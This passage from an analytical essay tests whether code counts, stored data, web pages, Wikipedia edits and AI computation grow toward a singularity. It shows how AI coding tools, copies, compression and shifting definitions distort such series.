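Copies distort the growth rate of a raw file count only if their share of files changes. A rise from 50 to 70 per cent over ten years would add about 5 percentage points a year. Rousseau and colleagues noted that how cloning changes over time was still an open question, so nobody can yet correct the raw series for it.

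### GitHub's record year

The archive study stops in 2018, and the most quoted numbers for recent years are GitHub's own. Under30CEO's *Agentic Coding Boom* (2026) gives three years of totals from GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026). A push is an upload of one or more commits. The last three columns are calculated assuming that each year ends in September.

| Unit | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | $1/g$, 2024–25 | $1/g$, 2025–26 | Line reaches zero |
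|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes | 5.2 billion | 6.7 billion | 17.9 billion | 3.9 years | 1.0 year | February 2026 |
| Commits | 10.0 billion | 12.9 billion | 34.3 billion | 3.9 years | 1.0 year | February 2026 |
| Merged pull requests | 402 million | 538 million | 1.3 billion | 3.4 years | 1.1 years | about the end of March 2026 |

All three lines put the singularity in early 2026, months before the data end. *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GitHub recorded 7.38 billion commits in September 2026, which is a huge but finite number. The agreement between the lines is not evidence of a singularity either, because the spread of AI coding agents raised all three counts at once.

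Monthly figures look even less like a smooth curve. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* (2026) reports 1.4 billion commits in April, 2.9 billion in August and 7.4 billion in September. Kumari's article reports that the September figure was more than five times that of a year earlier, so September 2025 had fewer than 1.5 billion. Commits had therefore barely grown in the seven months before April. The monthly figures also don't fit the annual total of 34.3 billion. Even if every month up to March had matched April, and May to July had matched August, the twelve months would add up to only about 29 billion.

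#### A fourteenfold rise that mostly wasn't

In April 2026 GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, wrote that there had been 1 billion commits in 2025 and that the site was now on pace for 14 billion. Daring Fireball's *Commits on GitHub Are Up 14× Year-Over-Year* (2026) took its title from the comparison. Six months later GitHub put commits for 2025 at 12.9 billion. The pace in April was only about 11 per cent above that figure.

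The figure of about a billion commits for 2025 was probably a count of pushes. GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025* (2025) uses the same number for pushes in its title and commits in its text, and IT Magazine's *Github Octaverse Jahresbericht* (2025) gives 82.2 million pushes a month, or 986 million a year. The newer report gives 6.7 billion pushes for 2025. The difference is likely because the older activity figures covered only public repositories unless GitHub stated otherwise, as @IT's *「Pythonを抜いた」 いま最も使用されている言語とは GitHubの年次調査「Octoverse 2025」* (2025) explains. *Software Collaboration Hits 5 Billion GitHub Commits* (2026), which WIPO, the UN's intellectual-property agency, compiled with GitHub, gives a third figure of close to 5 billion commits in 2025.

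Combining the old figure for 2025 with the new one for 2026 would give 34-fold growth in a single year. The count of merged pull requests changed much less between editions, from 519 million to 538 million, so it is safer to use when combining reports.

### What AI did to the units

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much each unit rises when a developer starts using AI. They followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matched each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier. They used the earlier year because a present-day comparison group would include people who use AI privately. Tools that complete a line as the developer types raised commits by 40 per cent. The cumulative effect was 140 per cent with agents that work under the developer's supervision and 180 per cent with agents that work alone.

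The effect shrinks at each step towards finished software. The last column shows how much each effect would add to yearly growth if every developer adopted all the tools over three years.

| Unit | Multiplied by | Added growth, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lines | 17.3 | 95 |
| Files changed | 3.9 | 45 |
| Commits | 2.8 | 34 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 | 31 |
| Repositories worked on | 1.5 | 14 |
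| Releases | 1.3 | 9 |

After developers adopt all the tools, they write about thirteen times as many lines of code for every release.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by the human work that remains at each step, such as reviewing and integrating changes. In their model, if the amount of code rises by a factor $A$ and human effort stays the same, output at the next step rises by

$$\left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

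Here $\theta$ is the percentage by which output rises when code rises by 1 per cent, and $\sigma$ measures how easily code can replace human effort. The estimated $\sigma$ is 0.25, which makes $\rho = -3$. As $A$ goes to infinity, the first term disappears and the gain approaches $(1-\theta)^{-1/3}$. With $\theta = 0.5$, an infinite supply of code would raise the next step's output by only 26 per cent. If the model is right, lines of code could diverge at a particular date while releases stayed finite, as long as people have to check the work. This limit would no longer apply if agents took over the checking.

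More new apps have appeared since mid-2025 in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen so far. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps are poor or people haven't found them.

The size of the effect on coding is less certain than it looks in the table. Developers choose when to adopt a tool, perhaps just as a busy project begins, and matching on past activity can't fully correct for that. A randomised trial by Becker and colleagues (2025), which Demirer and colleagues cite, found that agents made experienced developers 19 per cent less productive, though with older tools. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes 29 per cent of Python functions in the United States, yet has raised quarterly code contributions by only 3.6 per cent. That estimate averages over all developers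 and rests on earlier tools, so it doesn't contradict the 180 per cent for adopters of the newest ones, but it does show how uncertain any correction to the series would be.

#### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code. Porting its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust took 11 days, or nearly 49,000 lines a day. On Deshpande and Riehle's fitted curve, the 5,122 projects in their sample together added about 535,000 lines a month in the summer of 1998.

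A port is meant to preserve what a program does, perhaps while making it safer or faster. If the Rust version is about as long as the old one, a count of lines added rises by half a million, but a count of lines added minus lines removed hardly changes once the developers delete the old version. Removing duplicate files wouldn't correct the count of lines added, because no file in the new language matches an old one, so Software Heritage would record every translated file as original. The number of projects stays the same, and the number of releases rises by perhaps one. When such a port took years, developers rarely attempted one, so the difference between these counts mattered much less.

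### A change in cost that looks like a singularity

As with papers, AI tools speed up the growth of a code count only until everyone has adopted them. Suppose that commits and releases would both grow at a steady 20 per cent a year without AI, so that $1/g$ stays at 5 years. Suppose also that developers adopt AI tools at the invented pace below, and that the tools have the effects Demirer and colleagues measured.

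| Year | Developers using AI | $1/g$ for commits | $1/g$ for releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | | |
| 1 | 15% | 2.8 years | 4.4 years |
| 2 | 35% | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 3 | 70% | 1.9 years | 3.4 years |

Both columns fall almost along a straight line, as they would before a real singularity. The line for commits reaches zero three and a half years after the last reading, and the line for releases reaches it after about seven years. Neither date is meaningful, because the underlying growth is a steady 20 per cent. Better tools could start another rise before the first one ends, and a series of such rises would be hard to distinguish from lasting acceleration.

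Comparing the two dates provides a check, because commits and releases would share a critical date if both were powers of one hidden quantity heading for a singularity. A large disagreement between the dates from different units therefore suggests that the relation between the units has changed, which a tester with only one unit cannot detect.

No raw count of code is reliable enough for a growth test from 2023 to 2026. Lines, files and commits are unsuitable because the effort needed to produce them changed more than what they represent plausibly could have. Merged pull requests have a steadier definition, but @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026) reports that agents started over 40 per cent of new pull requests in September 2026, up from 17 per cent in March. Removing those wouldn't leave only human work, since GitHub can't detect every use of AI. Releases are the best unit,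 and a tester could exclude unused software by counting only releases that reach some minimum number of users. Even then, adoption might add 9 points a year, which is enough to create a false date. A count based on users could also stay flat while the stock of useful software grew, because people have only so many hours in which to run new programs.

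## Web content and stored data

Papers and programs vary in size and content, so a count of them shifts whenever the typical item changes. Using the world's total data as a proxy for knowledge seems to avoid this problem, because a bit is the same unit in a film as in a novel. The total depends on whether it covers the data that people and machines create, store or transmit, or only the distinct text that somebody could read. These quantities differ by many orders of magnitude.

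### One film, four quantities

Suppose that a finished film takes up 5 gigabytes and its dialogue runs to about 10,000 words. A streaming company keeps copies on 1,000 servers, and a million households watch it. (A gigabyte is a billion bytes. The terabyte, petabyte, exabyte and zettabyte are each a thousand times larger than the unit before.)

| Quantity | Amount | If a second million households watch |
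|---|---|---|
| Created (the finished film) | 5 gigabytes | No change |
| Stored | 5 terabytes | No change |
| Transmitted | 5 petabytes | Doubles |
| Distinct text (the dialogue) | 60 kilobytes | No change |

The company transmits more than 80 billion times as much data as the dialogue contains. A tester who measured traffic could record a doubling in a year when nobody wrote or filmed anything new.

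### The inventory of 1986 to 2007

The best historical inventory is by Hilbert and López (2011), in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*. They used more than 1,100 sources to cover 60 technologies, from vinyl records and newspapers to hard disks and mobile phones. A companion article in two parts, Hilbert and López (2012), in *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute*, explains how they turned such different devices into one unit:

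1. Count the devices of each kind and multiply by the capacity of one device. For an analogue device such as an old television, work out how many binary digits it would take to reproduce the picture on the screen.
2. Estimate how much of the content is text, sound, still images or video, and which compression software people used for each in that year.
3. Convert everything to the size it would have under the best compression available in 2007.

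As a formula, the total information is

$$I = \sum_i n_i h_i \frac{\kappa_i}{\kappa_i^{*}}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of devices, $h_i$ the hardware capacity of each, $\kappa_i$ the compression factor in use at the time and $\kappa_i^{*}$ the best factor of 2007. Compression removes whatever a receiver could have predicted, such as a background that stays the same from one video frame to the next. What remains approximates information in the sense of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who measured a message by how much uncertainty it removes.

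The correction for compression is large. In Hilbert and López's worked example, the best software of 2007 shrinks video to a sixtieth of its original size, and nobody compressed video in 1986. A megabyte of disk space filled with video held 0.017 megabytes of information in 1986, 0.33 in 1993, 0.45 in 2000 and 1 in 2007. Counting only disk space misses this growth, which was about 53 per cent a year from 1986 to 1993 and about 8 per cent a year from 1993 to 2007. The effect was smaller across all Internet traffic. A connection of a given speed carried three times as much information in 2007 as in 1986, which adds about 5 percentage points to annual growth.

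The next table gives their results. The 2012 growth rates include some revised estimates.

| Quantity | Amount in 2007 | Growth per year (2011) | Growth per year (2012) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 295 exabytes | 23% | 25% |
| Broadcasting | 1.9 zettabytes | 6% | 7% |
| Two-way telecommunication | 65 exabytes | 28% | 28% |
| General-purpose computing | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions per second | 58% | 61% |

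The capacity of specialised chips, such as graphics processors and the controllers inside appliances, grew even faster, at 86 per cent a year. Mother Jones (2011) quotes the original article's description of these capacities as growing at "clearly exponential rates".

The companion article by Hilbert and López probably misstates total communication in 2007. It gives 1.15 zettabytes, but later gives the same amount for 2000, and the 2011 article gives almost 2 zettabytes for 2007. *A review of large-scale 'How much information?' inventories* (Hilbert, 2015) repeats the lower figure. Using that figure would understate the growth of communication by more than 2 percentage points a year.

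#### The shape of the storage curve

Hilbert and López chose only four years because statistics on compression were scarce and unreliable. A power law with a singularity date has three free constants, so fitting it to four data points barely tests it.

Estimates of stored data show how sensitive a singularity date would be to measurement error. Hilbert and López give 2.6 exabytes for 1986, 54 for 2000 and a revised 309 for 2007, so annual growth rose from about 24 to 28 per cent. A power law through these three values diverges around 2073. With the original 2007 figure of 295 exabytes, it diverges around 2090. If the 2007 figure were 246 exabytes, a fifth below the revised estimate, the curve would be an ordinary exponential with no singularity. An error of that size is plausible in an inventory of everything from floppy disks to X-ray films.

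#### Capacity and copies

These storage figures also include unused space. Hilbert and López had no reliable statistics on how full the world's disks were, but they could compare capacity with use for the Internet. If every subscriber in 2007 had used the full advertised speed 24 hours a day, the traffic would have been 13.6 zettabytes, about 200 times the 68 exabytes that crossed the main networks.

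Copies widen the gap between storage and knowledge, because the method removes repetition within a file but counts a second copy of the file in full. A Berkeley team led by Peter Lyman and Hal Varian had tried to count only original information and estimated 2 to 3 exabytes for 1999. Storage capacity in 2000 was 54 exabytes. For television, the Berkeley team estimated that the world's stations produced 69 petabytes of original programming in 2002, while Hilbert and López estimated that the world's sets displayed about 16,000 times as much in 2000.

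Hilbert and López explain that a proper count of distinct information would require putting every file in the world on one giant disk and running a compression program that looks for repetition between files as well as within them. Whatever the program couldn't remove would be unique. Nobody can do this, so the share of duplicates and any change in it can only be guessed.

Even a perfect count of unique bits would mostly measure pictures. By their conversion, one minute of television contains as much information as 7.75 to 19 million written words. Paper is the inventory's closest category to readable text. eWeek's *Global Data Storage Capacity Totals 295 Exabytes* reports that information on paper grew from 8.7 to 19.4 petabytes between 1986 and 2007, or just under 4 per cent a year, while its share of all storage fell from 0.33 to 0.007 per cent. Paper also carries pictures and duplicates,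 and much text had moved to disks by 2007, so 4 per cent isn't the growth rate of text. It still suggests that the 25 per cent annual growth of storage is a poor measure of growth in writing.

### Did telecommunication outrun an exponential?

A commenter on the phase-transition conjecture thought the inventory's charts showed "just" exponential growth in storage and computing but faster growth in telecommunication, by a factor of about 40 between 2000 and 2007.

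That reading of the chart seems right. Growth of 28 per cent a year multiplies telecommunication by about 178 over the 21 years. If telecommunication grew 40-fold in the last seven years, it grew only about 4.5-fold in the first fourteen, so annual growth rose from about 11 per cent to about 69 per cent.

This accelerating growth isn't evidence for a singularity, because the sum of two ordinary exponentials can have the same shape. Suppose that in 1986 telephone calls made up nearly all telecommunication and grew at 5 per cent a year, while data traffic made up less than a thousandth of the total but grew at 80 per cent. The total then rises almost fivefold by 2000 and 37-fold in the next seven years, close to what the commenter saw. Its growth rate rises as data traffic becomes a larger share of the total, then settles at 80 per cent. The real mix did change in this way. According to Hilbert,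 telephone voice dominated two-way communication in the late 1980s, and text made up less than half a per cent of it. By 2007 text and other alphanumeric data, carried by web pages and large files, had reached almost 30 per cent.

Later data are more direct evidence against a critical date. A power law through the values for 1986, 2000 and 2007 diverges about seven months after the 2007 value, or about fifteen months after it if the factor was 30 instead of 40. Cisco's *Visual Networking Index IP Traffic Chart* projected that 175 exabytes would cross the Internet in 2010, up from 68 exabytes in 2007. That implies growth of about 37 per cent a year, roughly half the earlier rate. Cisco's number is a projection of raw traffic, but adding about 5 percentage points for better compression would still leave growth well below the earlier rate.

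The commenter similarly concluded that the trend had very probably slowed. If the doubling time had kept halving every seven years, traffic would have grown by a factor of $40^2$ from 2007 to 2014 and $40^4$ from 2014 to 2021, or about four billion in all. The commenter guessed that their own data use had grown by a factor of a thousand to a hundred thousand.

### The Global Datasphere

Most recent claims about the world's data come from IDC, a market-research company. IDC (2025) defines its Global Datasphere as the amount of data "created, captured, replicated, and consumed each year". This total combines several of the film's quantities. Datanami's *Global DataSphere to Hit 175 Zettabytes by 2025, IDC Says* notes that the tally doesn't distinguish between creating data and later copying or using it.

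The best-known figures are from an IDC white paper that predicted growth from 33 zettabytes in 2018 to 175 in 2025. Its sponsor, Seagate, makes disk drives and so has an interest in large numbers. *Flying Blind*, by IDC's chief executive (Larini, 2026), gives newer figures of 6.9 petabytes per second in 2025 and 17.1 in 2029, or about 218 and 540 zettabytes a year.

The 2025 figure is about a quarter above the old prediction, but it doesn't show that the prediction was too low. It comes from a forecast that IDC published in May 2025, with more than half of the year still to come. A tester who plots the series therefore has to separate estimates of the past from forecasts:

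| Interval | From | To | Growth per year | $1/g$ | Basis for the later value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2018 | 0.281 zettabytes | 33 zettabytes | 54% | 2.3 years | Estimate |
| 2018–2025 | 33 zettabytes | 218 zettabytes | 31% | 3.7 years | Forecast during the year |
| 2025–2029 | 218 zettabytes | 540 zettabytes | 25% | 4.4 years | Forecast |

If the figures are comparable, $1/g$ rises, so the growth rate is falling and there is no critical date to estimate. However, the 2007 figure comes from an earlier IDC series called the digital universe, which may have counted different things.

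The commenter who raised the telecommunication curve also suspected that the white paper's chart of the Datasphere was simply an exponential function, and the conjecture's author had the same impression. A smooth curve is expected for the years after 2018, since a forecaster has to assume some growth rate and a constant 27 per cent a year joins the two published figures. A curve fitted to these forecasts therefore recovers the forecaster's assumptions. The suspicion matters more for the earlier years, where real estimates would grow unevenly from year to year instead of by the constant ratio a formula produces. IDC could settle the question by publishing its yearly inputs.

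IDC has published much less about its method than Hilbert and López have. Hilbert compares their 300-page appendix with the 2008 edition of IDC's study, which had one page of notes on method, 52 listed sources and references to internal databases. IDC's figure of 281 exabytes for 2007 is close to the 295 exabytes of storage in his own inventory, but Hilbert warns that this is a coincidence, because IDC's total includes messages in transit, covers about half as many technologies and leaves the data uncompressed.

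The Datasphere is a poor proxy for knowledge even if every figure is accurate. Larini says that only one part in ten is original content. If that share had been two in ten seven years earlier, the extra copying alone would have added about 10 percentage points to the Datasphere's annual growth rate. IDC projected that connected devices would generate 79.4 zettabytes in 2025, equal to 45 per cent of the predicted 175, mostly from video equipment such as surveillance cameras. Higher-resolution cameras in car parks raise the total, but nobody learns anything from most of their footage.

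### Web pages and who writes them

Web pages are closer to text that people can read, but they are hard to count. An online calendar with a link to the next month can generate new addresses endlessly, so the number of pages counted depends on where a search engine stops crawling.

Pages also disappear. If people publish the same number of pages every year and a tenth of all existing pages vanish annually, the web stops growing once it holds ten years' worth of output, even though the total ever published keeps rising. Counting today's surviving pages by year of publication would instead overstate the growth of publishing, because fewer old pages survive. At the same rate of loss, it would overstate growth by about 10 percentage points a year.

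Since 2023, AI-written text has also become more common on the web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots by Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly copies a large part of the public web. They kept pages with at least 500 characters of main text and ran software that detects AI writing. Because such software sometimes mislabels both human and AI text, they estimated its error rates from labelled texts and from snapshots taken before 2022, when the web contained hardly any AI text. By August 2026, about 24 per cent of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited.

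The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was 27.5 per cent among the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses, and 11.6 per cent among the most connected. The corrected estimates for 2019 still range from 0.8 to 4.9 per cent, depending on how well connected the sites were. This suggests that some false alarms remain, though they are too few to explain the rise.

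The effect of AI pages on a page count depends on how many of them would have been published without AI. If none would have been, they added about 5 percentage points a year to the growth of the web until January 2025 and about 10 points a year afterwards, which would make a steadily growing web appear to accelerate. If people only used AI to write or polish pages that they would have published anyway, the count didn't change. The true effect is presumably somewhere in between, but detection software can't determine where.

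The acceleration in the AI share of the web may not last. Visokay and colleagues cite a study by Graphite, which found that the AI share of *newly published* English articles rose sharply at first and then stayed about level from early 2025 to early 2026. If the AI share of new pages stays level, the share of the whole web will keep rising towards it for years as new pages accumulate and old ones vanish, but ever more slowly. The Graphite data cover only articles in English, so they don't rule out faster change elsewhere.

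### Wikipedia's slowdown

Wikipedia avoids several of these problems because it keeps the date of every edit, discourages duplicates, and is written for people to read. Early studies found that it grew exponentially, with existing edits attracting further edits, which corresponds to $\varphi = 1$ in the feedback equation.

*The Singularity is Not Near* (Suh, Convertino and colleagues, 2009) examined whether Wikipedia's exponential growth had continued, using 224 million edits to the English edition up to October 2008. Most of its results exclude vandalism and automated edits. The number of monthly editors peaked at 820,532 in March 2007 and then fluctuated between 650,000 and 810,000. Monthly edits stopped growing at about the same time. These data serve as a holdout test of the exponential models that other researchers had fitted to earlier data, and the models failed it within two years.

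Suh and colleagues conclude that Wikipedia "has stopped growing". This is true of its monthly activity, but its contents are still growing. With a constant number of edits per month, the total number of edits rises linearly, which corresponds to $\varphi = 0$.

They suggest that editors had already covered the easy topics, that coordination took up more of editors' time, and that the community had become less welcoming to new material. Editors reversed 2.9 per cent of edits in 2005 and 5.8 per cent in 2008, and occasional contributors had their work reversed more often than regular ones. The share of new pages that survived fell from 78 per cent in 2005 to 72 per cent in 2007. They measured this resistance to new material but only speculated about the supply of easy topics, so they can't say how much each contributed.

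The date of the slowdown depends on whether one counts articles or editors. *A Two-Phase Model for Wikipedia Growth* (Stolfi, 2009) models the number of articles as two exponential phases with a transition centred on January 2006, more than a year before the number of editors peaked. Wikipedia had stopped letting anonymous users create articles in December 2005. The timing could be a coincidence, but a tester would have to rule out this change as the cause before treating the transition as evidence of a limit on knowledge.

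Wikipedia's editors proposed S-shaped curves that level off at 3, 3.5 or 4 million articles. The English edition passed 4 million in 2012 and 7 million in 2025, so all three limits were too low. It grew by roughly 350,000 articles a year from the 2.8 million that Suh and colleagues reported until 2012, and by roughly 230,000 a year afterwards, with no sign of a limit or a return to exponential growth. Suh and colleagues allowed for a limit that rises as the world's knowledge grows. That fits the later record better, but a limit that can rise at any speed would fit almost any slowdown.

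The result rules out power-law growth towards a singularity at a particular date for this encyclopedia over these years. It is weaker evidence about knowledge in general, because an encyclopedia summarises published work and deliberately omits most of it. Its editors could run short of suitable topics while research kept accelerating.

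## Computation used and information produced

Wikipedia articles and stored data are products of work. A tester can instead measure the work itself by counting the operations that computers, and perhaps brains, carry out. This input can grow at a very different rate from the output, which is the information people gain from those operations.

Opening a combination lock by trying every number takes up to a thousand tries if the lock has three digits and up to a million if it has six. The six-digit combination holds about 20 bits of information, twice as many as the three-digit one, so a thousand times as much work produces only twice the information.

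Better methods reduce the computation needed to produce the same information. To find a name in an alphabetical list of a million, a program that starts at the top makes about 500,000 comparisons on average. A program that checks the middle entry, discards the half that can't contain the name and repeats the process makes about 20. Both programs produce the same information, the name's position in the list, which is about 20 bits.

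If $C$ is the number of operations in a year and $e$ the average information gained per operation, the information gained is $I = eC$, and its growth rate is

$$g_I = g_C + g_e$$

Statistics on computing measure only $g_C$. They are a good guide to the growth of knowledge if $e$ stays roughly constant, but in AI it has not.

### How fast AI computation grows

Hilbert and López's inventory of all computing ends in 2007, and the best recent records cover only AI. These records usually measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, also expresses capacity as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same work.

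| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the ten leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 2.5 times | 2.4–2.7 |
| Capacity of the largest AI data centre | 2024–2026 | 3.3 times | 2.3–5.1 |
| Capacity of AI chips sold per quarter | 2022–2025 | 3.3 times | 2.7–4.1 |
| Computation to train a frontier language model | since 2020 | 5 times | 4–6 |

The first row comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). They searched public records for about 500 machines and multiplied the number of chips in each by the chip's advertised maximum speed. They fitted an exponential to the 57 machines that ranked in the world's top ten when they began operating. The number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, contributing about equally to the overall growth.

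Epoch AI estimates the capacity of data centres mainly from their power supply, using satellite images and permits. Its estimate of the growth rate is based on only ten successive record holders. It infers chip sales from company accounts. The number of operations in a training run is the machine's maximum speed multiplied by the length of the run and by the share of that speed the run achieves, often about 40 per cent. Colossus, a machine with 200,000 chips built by xAI, has a maximum speed of $2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP per second. At 40 per cent of that speed, it would need about 72 days to perform $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, which is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest known training run.

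Training computation has grown faster than the machines' computing capacity partly because training runs have become longer, by a factor of about 1.4 each year. Epoch AI attributes roughly a third of the growth in training computation since 2018 to longer runs and warns that this growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop lengthening.

The operation is also not a fully stable unit, because developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit ones, which are less precise but faster to process. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading company-owned machines grew 2.7-fold a year in 16-bit operations, but 3.0-fold when they rated each machine by its fastest format. Maximum speed also leaves out memory and communication between chips, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists as components of a new index of hardware performance. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports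 that, by that index, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Is the growth rate rising?

All the growth rates in the table come from fitted exponentials, so they can't show whether growth is speeding up.

In May 2024, Epoch AI tested whether training computation had grown exponentially or hyperbolically. It resampled its data 1,000 times and fitted both curves to each sample. For notable models, a broad set that includes highly cited and widely used systems, the hyperbolic curve scored better in 24 per cent of the samples. For frontier models, those in the top ten by training computation at their release, it never scored better. Growth in the training computation of frontier models had slowed around 2018 to about 4.2 times a year, compared with 5.3 times a year over the whole period from 2010.

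The result for frontier models is strong evidence against acceleration over those years, but it doesn't rule out every power law. A power law with a free exponent and no limit on its singularity date can approximate an exponential as closely as needed, so it should score at most about 5 points worse on a data set of this size, which is the penalty for its extra constant. Epoch AI's hyperbolic curve scored 37 points worse, so either its form or the limits of the search must have prevented it from approximating the exponential that closely.

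Growth in installed capacity also seems to be slowing. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing capacity tripled in 2025 and that new installations were 2.7 times those of 2024, which implies that the stock grew about 3.9-fold in 2024. According to Epoch AI's October 2026 analysis, the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. If that rate holds throughout 2026, the stock will grow about 2.7-fold that year.

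| Year | Growth of installed AI capacity | $1/g$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.9 times | 0.7 years |
| 2025 | 3.0 times | 0.9 years |
| 2026 (projected) | 2.7 times | 1.0 year |

$1/g$ rises instead of falling towards zero. A tester who had seen only the surge of 2023 could easily have found a critical date. In Epoch AI's sales table, the capacity of Nvidia's AI chips sold per quarter rose by 8 per cent between the second and fourth quarters of 2022, then almost tripled over the next two quarters as the H100 arrived. A straight line through the values of $1/g$ for these two periods reaches zero in early March 2023.

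The same table covers Nvidia from 2022 and Google from late that year, but other makers only from 2024. Epoch AI considers the effect of this change minimal because it estimates that those makers accounted for less than 10 per cent of production in early 2024. But by its own figures, they made up about 25 per cent of the capacity sold in the first quarter of 2024. If their share had been as large in earlier years, the fitted growth of 3.3 times a year would fall to about 2.9.

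The record for the largest single machine gives the best case for acceleration. Pilz and colleagues estimate that Colossus in March 2025 was over 50 times as fast as Summit, the American government machine that led in January 2019, which implies growth by a factor of about 1.9 a year. (One of their footnotes gives Summit's speed as $3.5 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP per second, which would reduce the factor to 1.3, but that speed appears to be ten times too high.) Since August 2024 the largest data centre has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year. A straight line through the values of $1/g$ for these two periods reaches zero in late 2029.

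That date is very sensitive to the data used. Summit was unusually fast for its time, which lowers the first growth rate, and the second could plausibly be from 2.3 to 5.1. The two series also use different precisions and define a site differently. Epoch AI's list of planned data centres implies growth of about 2.7 times a year from May 2026 to January 2028, with $1/g$ rising again. Construction plans can change, but Epoch AI thinks the record is unlikely to grow faster than its present trend through 2028.

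### Adding people and machines

Total machine computation depends on the number of chips multiplied by their speed, so if both grow exponentially, the total does too. Adding two exponentials with different growth rates does not give an exponential, which affects the proposal to add human and machine computation into one total, using a conversion factor taken from the fit.

Suppose that human capacity grows at 1 per cent a year and machine capacity at 50 per cent, and that machines start with 1 per cent of the total. If $s$ is the machines' share, the total grows at

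$$1\% \times (1-s) + 50\% \times s$$

| Year | Machines' share | Growth of the total | $1/g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.5% | 68 years |
| 5 | 7% | 4.3% | 24 years |
| 10 | 35% | 17.9% | 6.1 years |
| 11.6 | 50% | 25.5% | 4.4 years |
| 15 | 79% | 39.8% | 3.0 years |
| 20 | 96% | 48.3% | 2.5 years |
| 30 | 99.9% | 50.0% | 2.5 years |

The growth rate here can never exceed 50 per cent, so there is no critical date. For the first decade, though, this looks like growth towards a singularity, and a power law through the totals for years 0, 5 and 10 diverges about six months after year 10. $1/g$ levels off at 2.5 years, but a tester would have to wait until about year 15 to see this clearly.

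The conversion factor, which sets how much each machine counts, affects when growth accelerates but not the eventual growth rate. Multiplying the factor by ten makes the two kinds of capacity equal 5.8 years earlier, and dividing it by ten makes them equal 5.8 years later. A tester who estimates the factor as part of the fit therefore allows the acceleration to fall wherever it best matches a singularity.

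The number of H100s that one person counts as could fall anywhere in a wide range. Companies had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and the world has about eight billion people. If the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year from then on, machines would match people in mid-2027 with one person counted as a hundredth of an H100, in mid-2032 with one person counted as one H100, and in mid-2037 with one person counted as a hundred. This conversion factor therefore needs evidence from outside the fit, such as how long people and machines take to do the same research tasks. Even then, the factor would change as software improved.

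#### A check against the 1960 curve

Existing data suggest that people and computers together, at a fixed conversion factor, could not have stayed on the 1960 population curve. The curve was about 0.4 billion above the actual population in 1997 and about 2.6 billion above it in 2007, so the contribution of computers would have had to grow roughly sixfold in ten years. At the 58 per cent a year that Hilbert and López found for general-purpose computing, it grew almost a hundredfold.

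The fit also fails before 1993, when population alone was above the curve, so computers would have had to count as a negative number of people. Refitting the curve, counting only the computers used for science, or raising computing power to an exponent below 1 could avoid both failures. Each change gives the fit more freedom, so a later match would be weaker evidence and would need a new holdout test.

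### The same result from fewer operations

More computation doesn't always mean a more capable model. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computation than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI concentrated on post-training, the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text, and applied it to a smaller model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed about $10^{27}$ FLOP of initial training to continue the pattern of earlier releases, each of which used roughly a hundred times as much computation as the one before.

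A plot of the training computation of OpenAI's flagship models would show a fall in 2025, though Epoch AI thought GPT-6 would probably not repeat it. Measuring only training runs also leaves out much of the work behind a model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that most of OpenAI's computation in 2024 went to experiments. Researchers learn even from experiments that never become a product.

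Researchers describe improvements in method as *algorithmic efficiency*. If a later model matches an earlier one with a third of the training computation, efficiency has tripled. Estimates of the yearly gain range from about 3 times to about 60. The low figure comes from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of language models released between 2012 and 2023. They found that the computation needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Aaron Scher's 2025 estimate of up to 60 times uses more recent models and measures how much less computation later models need to reach an earlier level of capability.

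These estimates measure different things, and a gain in predicting the next word of a text need not equal a gain in solving problems. When a small model learns from the output of a large one, counting only the small model's computation overstates the gain in efficiency.

The choice of efficiency estimate matters more than any uncertainty in the hardware figures. Effective computation is the number of operations multiplied by efficiency. Training computation grows 5 times a year, so effective computation grows 15 times a year on the low estimate and 300 times on the high one. After three years the two results differ by a factor of 8,000.

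Joining the estimates can also create the appearance of a singularity. Suppose a tester applied a gain of 3 to the years 2012–2023 and a gain of 60 to 2024 and 2025. The growth of effective computation would appear to jump from 15-fold to 300-fold a year, and a line through the two values of $1/g$ would reach zero around 2031. That date could come entirely from the switch between definitions, so a tester should use one definition throughout, even if it covers a shorter period.

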